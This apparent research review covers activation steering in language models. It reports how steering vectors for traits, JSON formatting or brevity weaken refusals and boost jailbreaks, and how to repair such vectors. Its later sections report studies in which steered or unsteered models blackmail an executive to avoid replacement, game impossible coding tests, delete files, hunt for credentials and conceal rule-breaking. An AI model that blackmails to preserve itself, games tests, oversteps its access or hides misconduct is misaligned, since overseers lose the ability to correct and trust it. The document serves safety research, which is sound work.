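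Prompting the model to correct itself helped more than training it to do so. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and succeeded in 14.8%, so about half of the restarts failed. The researchers also fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. The training did not include any steering, so a different training method might work.

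Even in the best case, the model failed to recover in about 85% of answers. Recovery also depended on steering strength, because weak steering caused no obvious error to correct and strong steering made the text too repetitive to repair. But the study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed answers in which the model returned to the subject without saying so.

The larger gap is that all the features were irrelevant rather than harmful. A paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is an obvious mistake, but a steered model that helps with a scam when asked is still on topic. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content as an open question. They also note that a model can't distinguish hostile steering from steering meant to make it safer, and might resist both.

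### Reporting an injected concept

A model would get an earlier warning of steering if it could notice it in its activations, before it affected the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models can do this. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 words, Lindsey made a vector by recording the model's activations for a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average activations for other words.

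When Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. Other details in such replies, including descriptions of how the injection felt, may be invented.

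Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the detections. Detection worked best for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

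Lindsey had told the model in the prompt what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. The rate might be even lower in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks.

Steering can also mislead a model about its own earlier output. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept for that word into the activations before the forced answer, the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. A model that uses its earlier activations to judge whether an answer was its own can therefore be wrong when steering has changed those activations.

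*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models also detect injected vectors at moderate rates, again without false alarms. Models with only pretraining lacked this ability. Refusal training seems to hide part of it, since removing refusal directions improved detection by 53%. A trained adjustment to the activations improved it by 75%. Models may therefore be able to detect more than they report.

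### Training a model to hold its ground

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts not in the training data. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. The weakest detected only 43.3% of the injections. None of the trained models raised a false alarm on clean inputs.

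Detection worked only for steering vectors similar to those used in training. When the researchers computed vectors for the same concepts with methods that gave very different directions, the detection rate was close to zero. A detector trained this way might therefore miss the random directions and unrelated features that can break refusals.

Surprisingly, the trained models were easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. In Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended wrong answer in 14.1% of trials before training and 39.6% after. The other four became more susceptible by 4 to 14 percentage points. This is partly because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The trained models could report the steering, but this did not counteract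 its effect on the next word.

The training also reduced safety. Without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% before the training. With steering towards compliance, its compliance rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original model's at every strength tested. Gemma also lost much of its general ability, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the training preserved detection and did less damage, but the mathematics score still fell to 33.2%.

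Training aimed at the refusal itself has worked better. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary requests paired with its original answers. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this training.

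| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreak text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a standard comparison of answers to ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Extending the refusal deeper into the answer protected the model against several different attacks, which is good evidence for the shallow alignment hypothesis. However, the automated jailbreaks still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests, and further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety.

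Qi and colleagues tried to counter that last threat by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but to only 4.6% when the limit was applied. The limit protects a model when its developer controls the fine-tuning, for instance through a paid service, but not once someone else has the weights.

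*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the safety decision near the start, but makes it explicit. The model first writes an assessment and a decision, and the decision governs the rest of the answer. The changes from training spread across the assessment, peak around the decision and then fade. A refusal no longer depends on a few habitual opening words. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates.

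Qi and colleagues did not test their models under activation steering, so their success rates don't apply to it. Recovery training teaches a model to react to harmful text already in its answer, while steering can keep changing the model's activations at every token. Llama-3.3-70B recovered from off-topic text far less reliably when steering continued than when it stopped, and recovery training may also lose some of its benefit under continued steering.

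## Can steering for a harmless purpose weaken the rules by accident?

A company might steer a chatbot to make its answers shorter, friendlier or easier for other software to read. These goals are unrelated to refusals, but even steering in a random direction can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, so steering for a harmless purpose might do the same. Several studies published in 2026 tested vectors built to produce a particular trait or format. Each found some vectors that made models easier to misuse, especially when the user also tried a jailbreak.

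### Nine traits in six models

In March 2026, Li and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a safety audit of contrastive steering vectors. They tested six open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to build vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and a preference for short-term reward. None of the traits was explicitly about refusing. They steered each model towards and away from each trait, at multipliers of up to 1.5.

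The researchers gave the steered models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple public jailbreaks. One targets the opening words of an answer, and the other targets the phrases models use to refuse. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers left incoherent answers out of the count.

Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, steering towards some traits often raised it by more than 30 points. The largest rise in the audit was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Combining steering with a jailbreak can also work when neither works alone. Qwen 14B refused a request about counterfeit money when researchers used only a jailbreak or only steered it towards sycophancy, but complied when they did both.

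Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the attack success rate, perhaps because an agreeable model is less likely to refuse requests. Less predictably, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or towards opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the rate. Steering away from a trait had roughly the opposite effect, so a company that reduced sycophancy this way might make its model harder to jailbreak.

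The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because scores on two tests of general knowledge mostly changed by less than 5 points, even for vectors that greatly changed how often jailbreaks succeeded.

According to the caption of the paper's opening figure, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one. The 38-point rise is far larger than the paper's usual change without a jailbreak. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tested the same trait in the same model at a multiplier of 1.5. The rate rose by 8.1 points without a jailbreak and by 39.1 points with the one that targets refusal phrases. The 42% therefore probably describes steering combined with a jailbreak, despite the caption.

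In other models, steering can have large effects even without a jailbreak. In the follow-up, a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised the rate in Llama 3.1 8B by 43.7 points on requests without one. Developers usually regard corrigibility as a safety property.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain these results by geometry. If a steering vector points partly against the refusal direction, adding it weakens the refusal signal, whatever the vector is for. They measured the overlap with the cosine similarity:

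cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ × ‖r‖)

Here v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, defined as the average activations on harmful requests minus the average activations on harmless ones. A negative cosine between them means v points partly against refusal.

Suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0) and a vector for sycophancy is v = (−1, −2, 2). The vector has length 3 and its dot product with r is −1, so the cosine is −1/3. Adding v at a multiplier of 1.5 lowers the activation along r by 1.5. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever this activation is above 2. If a harmful request starts at 5, steering lowers it to 3.5, and the model still refuses. If a jailbreak has already lowered the activation to 3, steering lowers it to 1.5, and the model complies. This would explain why steering does much more damage when combined with a jailbreak.

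To test the account, the researchers calculated how fast the attack success rate changed with the multiplier m for each vector:

slope = [rate at m = 1.5 − rate at m = −1.5] / 3

They then fitted a separate straight line for each model and condition, predicting the slope from the cosine. The table shows R², the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the line accounts for.

| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbreak targeting opening words | Jailbreak targeting refusal phrases |
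|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main analysis uses the middle column, where the overlap explains at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest. The smallest model is an exception only in that column, where steering changed the jailbreak's success rate by just 1.4 points on average, leaving little variation to explain. Each line is based on only nine vectors, so the individual values are imprecise, but the pattern recurs across models and conditions.

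Whether a vector points towards or against refusal also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced these false refusals. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points towards refusal and sharply increased them. Some of the apparent safety gains in the audit may therefore come from models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

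A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the change, so the researchers removed the overlap from each vector and repeated the tests. In the example, v − (v · r)r gives (0, −2, 2), which has no component along r. The average size of the change in attack success rate fell by 11% in the smallest model, 15% in Gemma, about 20% in the other three Qwen models and 25% in Llama. In Qwen 14B, under the jailbreak targeting opening words, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The average includes both rises and falls, so removing the overlap also undid some accidental improvements in safety.

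These reductions are surprisingly small if the overlap explains most of the differences between vectors. One possible reason is that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. If (0, 1, 0) also contributes to refusal in the example, the repaired vector (0, −2, 2) still weakens refusal. Vectors that oppose one refusal direction may tend to oppose the others too. The cosine with the measured direction would then predict the total damage, even though that direction causes only part of it. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers can turn the repaired vector back into something that affects the refusal direction.

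Llama 3.1 8B fits the account less well, because in Li and Kasneci's tests, steering it in either direction could make jailbreaks more successful. A simple linear effect would raise their success rate in one direction and lower it in the other.

### Vectors for compliance and formatting

*Steering Externalities*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and IBM, tested two vectors closer to what a business might use. The first was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. To make it, the researchers paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer, then extracted the direction that separated the two. They added it at nine layers. The second was meant to make models answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. The researchers extracted it from 400 prompts with and without an instruction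 to use JSON, and applied it at one layer.

Both vectors worked as intended in all three models tested. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 7B and from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 8B. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then tried 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Compliance steering raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. They also used an automated jailbreak, which keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. It succeeded on 77% of the requests in Llama 2 without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. The attacker in this test could only send text, like a user of a model that its developer had steered.

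Two other automated jailbreaks also worked better on steered models, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests. With JSON steering, one jailbreak's success rate rose from 10% to 14%, a difference of two answers.

The compliance vector is weak evidence that steering can weaken the rules by accident. It is built from the difference between helpful answers and refusals, so it would be expected to reduce refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Steering toward JSON output is better evidence, because asking for a data format has nothing to do with what the model should refuse.

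Refusals also proved difficult to measure. On another set of harmful requests, one classifier counted 25% of the unsteered Llama 3's answers as refusals and another counted 86%. Both figures fell after compliance steering, to 11% and 30%, but the size of the drop depended on the classifier.

### Harmful requests that look harmless

*Steering Externalities* also examined how steering changes a model's internal picture of a request. In the unsteered Llama 3, a linear probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy across the layers. The probe's score is w · h, where h is the activation and w is the probe's direction, and a high score means harmful. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score to:

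w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is negative, every request looks less harmful than before, and some cross the boundary. This closely resembles the Munich account, because Li and colleagues' refusal direction also comes from the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

To see whether steering moved harmful requests into the harmless group, the researchers reduced the activations at layer 30 to two dimensions and drew a line between the two groups. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, compared with 58.2% after JSON steering.

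Maps of this kind distort distances, and the paper presents the line only as an illustration. Its results show that the percentages don't predict behaviour well. JSON steering moved almost as many requests across the line as compliance steering, but it reduced Llama 3's refusals by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the classifier, while compliance steering reduced them by 14 or 56. Steering may make a request look less harmful without making the model answer it, which fits earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

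The researchers tried to repair the compliance vector by rebuilding it from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals, so that it would represent answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. In Llama 3, the attack success rate without a jailbreak fell from 36% with the old vector to 5% with the new one, compared with 4% for the unsteered model in the same test. Under the automated jailbreak, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model refused one in 100 harmless requests with the new vector, none with the old one and two without steering. Because the unsteered model refused so few, this test could show little about whether the new vector was still useful.

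### A test that plain requests can miss

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, also studied steering to reduce unnecessary refusals, using five methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They distinguished three possible side effects. Steering could damage the model's fluency and general ability, stop it from refusing plainly harmful requests, or make those refusals easier to break with a jailbreak.

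All five methods reduced unnecessary refusals and largely passed the first two checks, but they all made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Even methods designed to preserve proper refusals had this effect. One of them finds a direction for unnecessary refusals and another for proper ones, then removes the overlap before steering. The Munich researchers' repair uses the same idea and also left much of the problem unsolved.

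*Steering Externalities* reported a jump to 38.5%, which conflicts with the finding that plain refusals survived. The results might differ because the researchers steered at different strengths and at different numbers of layers. Either way, a developer who tested a steered model only on plainly harmful requests could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that none had checked whether such safeguards held up under attack.

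The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to refusals. The researchers steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models relied on the document more often and could still answer questions without one, but irrelevant text also misled them more easily.

### Repairing a steering vector

Li and Kasneci argue that the safety cost of a vector is largely separable from its useful effect. Instead of removing a known refusal direction, they search for the direction whose removal does the most for safety. For each candidate, they subtract the vector's component along it and stretch the rest to the vector's original length. The search changes the direction to make one quantity as small as possible while keeping two others within limits:

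1. The safety loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests. It rises if words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", become less likely in the first four tokens of the answer.
2. The effect loss measures how far the repaired vector's predictions differ from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the intended trait. It must stay below a small tolerance ε.
3. The false-refusal loss measures whether refusal words become more likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It must not rise above zero.

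The researchers combine the three into one formula:

L = L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false

The search adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ as it runs. If the repaired vector's effect strays too far from the intended one, λ₁ rises and increases the penalty for that error. Once the effect is back within the tolerance, λ₁ falls, so safety again counts for more in the search. λ₂ works the same way for false refusals. For the smaller models, one search takes about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor.

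They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models, with no jailbreak and with six jailbreaks. The search had used only three of the six jailbreaks. The table gives the average attack success rate at a multiplier of 1.

| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Refusal direction removed | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
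| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The optimised vectors also worked well against the three jailbreaks that the search had not used. Their intended effect, as scored by a language model, was 88% of its original size in Qwen 14B and slightly above the original in the other two models. False refusals of borderline requests rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering.

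The clearest example of steering for a harmless purpose is a vector that shortens answers. In Qwen 7B, it raised the average attack success rate by 8 points, and the rate under one jailbreak by 26 points. After optimisation, the vector shortened answers just as much, but the average attack success rate was 12.3 points lower than without steering.

Removing a harmful part from an otherwise neutral vector would only return rates to the unsteered level. But removing a component can also make a vector promote refusals, which could explain why rates fell below that level. In the earlier example, removing the component along (−0.8, −0.6, 0) turns (−1, −2, 2) into (0.6, −0.8, 2), which points slightly towards the refusal direction (1, 0, 0) instead of against it. The search may therefore find a safer substitute for the vector rather than isolate the part that did the damage. This may not matter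 to a developer, but it makes the lower rates weaker support for the claim that the two parts were separate to begin with.

When the researchers removed both limits on the search, the corrigibility vector in Llama lost its intended effect and false refusals rose by 50 points, although the attack success rate fell to just below the unsteered level. Even with the limits in place, there was a trade-off. For power-seeking in Qwen 14B, the strictest tolerance kept about 93% of the original effect, while one ten times looser kept only 40% but lowered the attack success rate by a further 1.3 points.

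Some of the damage remains at high strengths. The paper reports that no optimised vector raised the rate by more than 5 points, but this is true only of averages over the three traits. At a multiplier of 1.5, the optimised corrigibility vector still raised Llama's rate by 12.5 points under one jailbreak and by 7.1 points without a jailbreak, compared with 47.2 and 43.7 points for the original vector.

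Each vector also needs its own search for the direction to remove. A sycophancy vector raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate by 10.6 points. When the researchers removed the average of the directions they had found for the three traits, the vector still raised the rate by 4.7 points. Removing the direction found for that specific vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The researchers tested vectors one at a time, so it is unknown whether repaired vectors remain safe when a developer combines several.

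### From small open models to frontier models

None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and some, such as Llama 2, date from 2023. Several were also easy to attack before steering. Qwen 7B, for example, had an attack success rate of 24.5%.

Li and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive. Under the jailbreak targeting opening words, each 0.1 drop in a vector's cosine raised the attack success rate by an extra 12.5 points per unit of the multiplier in Qwen 7B, 18 in Qwen 14B and 19 in Qwen 32B. But the vectors differ in length, so the same multiplier can steer some models harder than others. Li and Kasneci halved the multiplier for Qwen 14B in their search because its activations were larger at the steered layer. Without a jailbreak, the figures for the four Qwen models were all between 2 and 3 points, with no clear trend.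 Four sizes from one family are too few to predict what happens in much larger models.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more worrying for frontier developers. It resisted attacks best of the three models in the follow-up, which succeeded only 1.5% of the time on average before steering. Steering raised that average to 12.5%, and the worst combination of trait and jailbreak succeeded 51.2% of the time. A model that resists attacks well before steering may therefore resist them poorly afterwards, so frontier developers can't rely on safety tests of the unsteered model.

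Frontier models may have protections that these models lacked, such as external filters and training to stop partway through a harmful answer. Outsiders also can't add vectors to a model whose weights are private, so this could happen only if the developer steered the model or let customers steer it.

The size of the effect in a frontier model is therefore unknown, but some effect is likely, because nothing prevents a vector built for another purpose from changing the activations that produce refusals. *Steering Externalities* recommends treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests, including jailbreaks, whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change. For a frontier developer, these tests would cost little compared with training the model, and they would measure the effect directly instead of leaving the developer to guess from results on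 small models.

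## Can steering cause misconduct that nobody asked for?

In most of the refusal experiments, a user asked for something harmful and steering affected whether the model complied. But a model that works as an agent, with access to email or a company's code, can also do harm that no user requested. Researchers have tested whether steering with vectors for emotions, or with features for the characters a model can play, makes such harm more likely.

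### Building vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a version of the contrastive method. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who experienced that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

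The researchers subtracted the average across all the emotions from the average for each emotion. The resulting vectors could still contain things unrelated to emotion. To reduce these, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the main directions along which those activations varied. They then removed from each vector enough of these directions to account for half of the variance in the neutral activations.

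The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, the user mentioned taking. As the dose approached a life-threatening amount, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood of the model.

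Emotion features also affect the model's choices. The researchers had Sonnet choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

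Other models have similar emotion vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built them for two small open models and found that the vectors' main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 in Claude. They did not test steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed the output of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

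### Blackmail before a shutdown

In the best-known test of misconduct, the model manages email at a fictional company under the name Alex. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who gave models harmless business goals and then put them under conflicting pressure. Models from every developer tested sometimes behaved maliciously, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material.

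Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read other people's desperate emails, and became active again during the model's own reasoning. Its activation rose sharply as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine email.

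A reading like this might accompany blackmail without causing it, so the researchers steered the model. They state steering strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation. *Registering a prediction based on Anthropic's emotions paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the paper's results at a strength of 0.05, which means the added vector is one-twentieth of that average length.

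| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because equal steering in opposite directions had opposite effects with both vectors. The steered model's reasoning also stayed coherent enough to carry out a plan, although it became frantic. Steered away from "calm", the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." But this version of the model already blackmailed people in about a fifth of runs without steering, so steering strengthened or weakened an existing tendency rather than creating a new one.

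Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail. With strong steering, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage. This would look like an improvement if only blackmail were counted. Turning down "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant.

The effect was much weaker in *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, also at a strength of 0.05. Gemma chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but it doesn't explain why adding "calm" lowered the rate by only 4 points when it had eliminated blackmail in Sonnet.

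Claude Haiku 4.5 is a harder case because it generally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. In preliminary results from May 2026, Anthropic researchers raised several features related to desperation, and only one made Haiku blackmail the executive. As with the look-alike features for green, their connections explained the difference. The effective feature fed into later features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. A company monitoring Haiku for "desperation" could therefore easily pick a feature that has no influence on the model's behaviour.

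### Cheating with and without visible emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied reward hacking, using programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one task, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found a mathematical property shared by all the test cases and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work in general. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

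Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, from about 5% to 70% according to a secondary account of the study, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

The two ways of increasing cheating produced very different text. With "calm" turned down, the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and openly wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. With "desperate" turned up, it cheated just as much, but in some cases its reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. A reviewer looking for signs of stress in the reasoning would have missed these cases, but one who checked the code might have caught them.

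Steering may explain less of the composed text than it seems to, because models often cheat quietly without it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes tests of unsteered models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts. It obeyed an instruction not to edit the test file, but fitted its solution to a faulty test. It had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers asked it about 200 dilemmas. Across three models, there were 264 cases of cheating, and the models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of them. In tasks like these, steering adds to a tendency that some current models already have.

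### When calm makes a model reckless

In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic found that calmness made destructive actions by a coding agent more likely, whereas the blackmail and cheating results suggest that a calmer model is safer. These actions included deleting files that the user had not asked the agent to delete. For the model's system card, a published safety assessment, researchers took real transcripts from inside the company, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

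Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". The researchers suggest that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. In unsteered transcripts, too, positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

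Raising a feature for misconduct can prevent the misconduct. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When the researchers strongly raised a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often refused to continue and flagged the task as unsafe. Lowering the feature also stopped the search, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and a larger one to refusals. The researchers think such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it, so that at low strengths the feature mainly makes the model consider the action, and at high strengths the disapproval has the stronger effect.

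### Desperation, or just being stuck?

If steering with the "calm" vector prevents blackmail but makes the model more likely to delete files, the vectors may not be working as emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that they could be proxies for how the model represents its situation. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also capture what those characters have in common, such as running out of options. The model may have learned that someone who has run out of options takes extreme measures. Steering with "desperate" would then cause misconduct because the vector overlaps with the model's representation of being trapped.

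Peiris cites the composed cheating as evidence, since one would expect a model driven by desperation to sound desperate. The system card describes another example, in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable theorem. Its "desperate" reading fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof. Peiris reads this as a change from having no path to having one. An emotional account also fits both examples, because desperate people can stay outwardly composed, and people feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem. The destructive actions are better evidence for Peiris's view. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, both made the model more careful, which is easier to explain if both put it in a situation that calls for caution.

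Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not what the direction represents. Peiris therefore proposes comparing emotion vectors with autoencoder features on the same episodes. In two rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up, once with code that disabled itself after running. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic published no emotion readings for these episodes. If those readings were flat, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss this kind of deception.

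Another objection is that words such as "desperate" suggest that the model feels something. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* that critics on social media accused Anthropic of treating Claude like a person. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that models feel anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, which the model produces using abstract representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic had anticipated the criticism, writing in its summary of the study that calling a model "desperate" refers to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity", and that avoiding such terms altogether could lead researchers to overlook important behaviour.

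Other writers accept the functional definition but not always the word "emotion". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotion to a laptop's memory, which stores information without any experience of remembering. Rust thinks a different term would probably cause less confusion, but finds no good alternative. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the study as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. The blackmail and cheating rates would be the same whatever the researchers called the vectors.

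### Features for bad characters

Features for a type of character can also cause misconduct. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI later trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

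Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features whose activity increased by a large amount after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

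The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, although nobody had fine-tuned that model on bad examples. Lowering it suppressed misconduct in models that had been fine-tuned on such examples. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Different features led to different faults. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while raising a feature for satire did cause factual errors.

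The OpenAI researchers suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. In their view, training it on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to fit the examples, and this also brings out the character's other habits. The toxic persona feature became more active when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment caused by insecure code.

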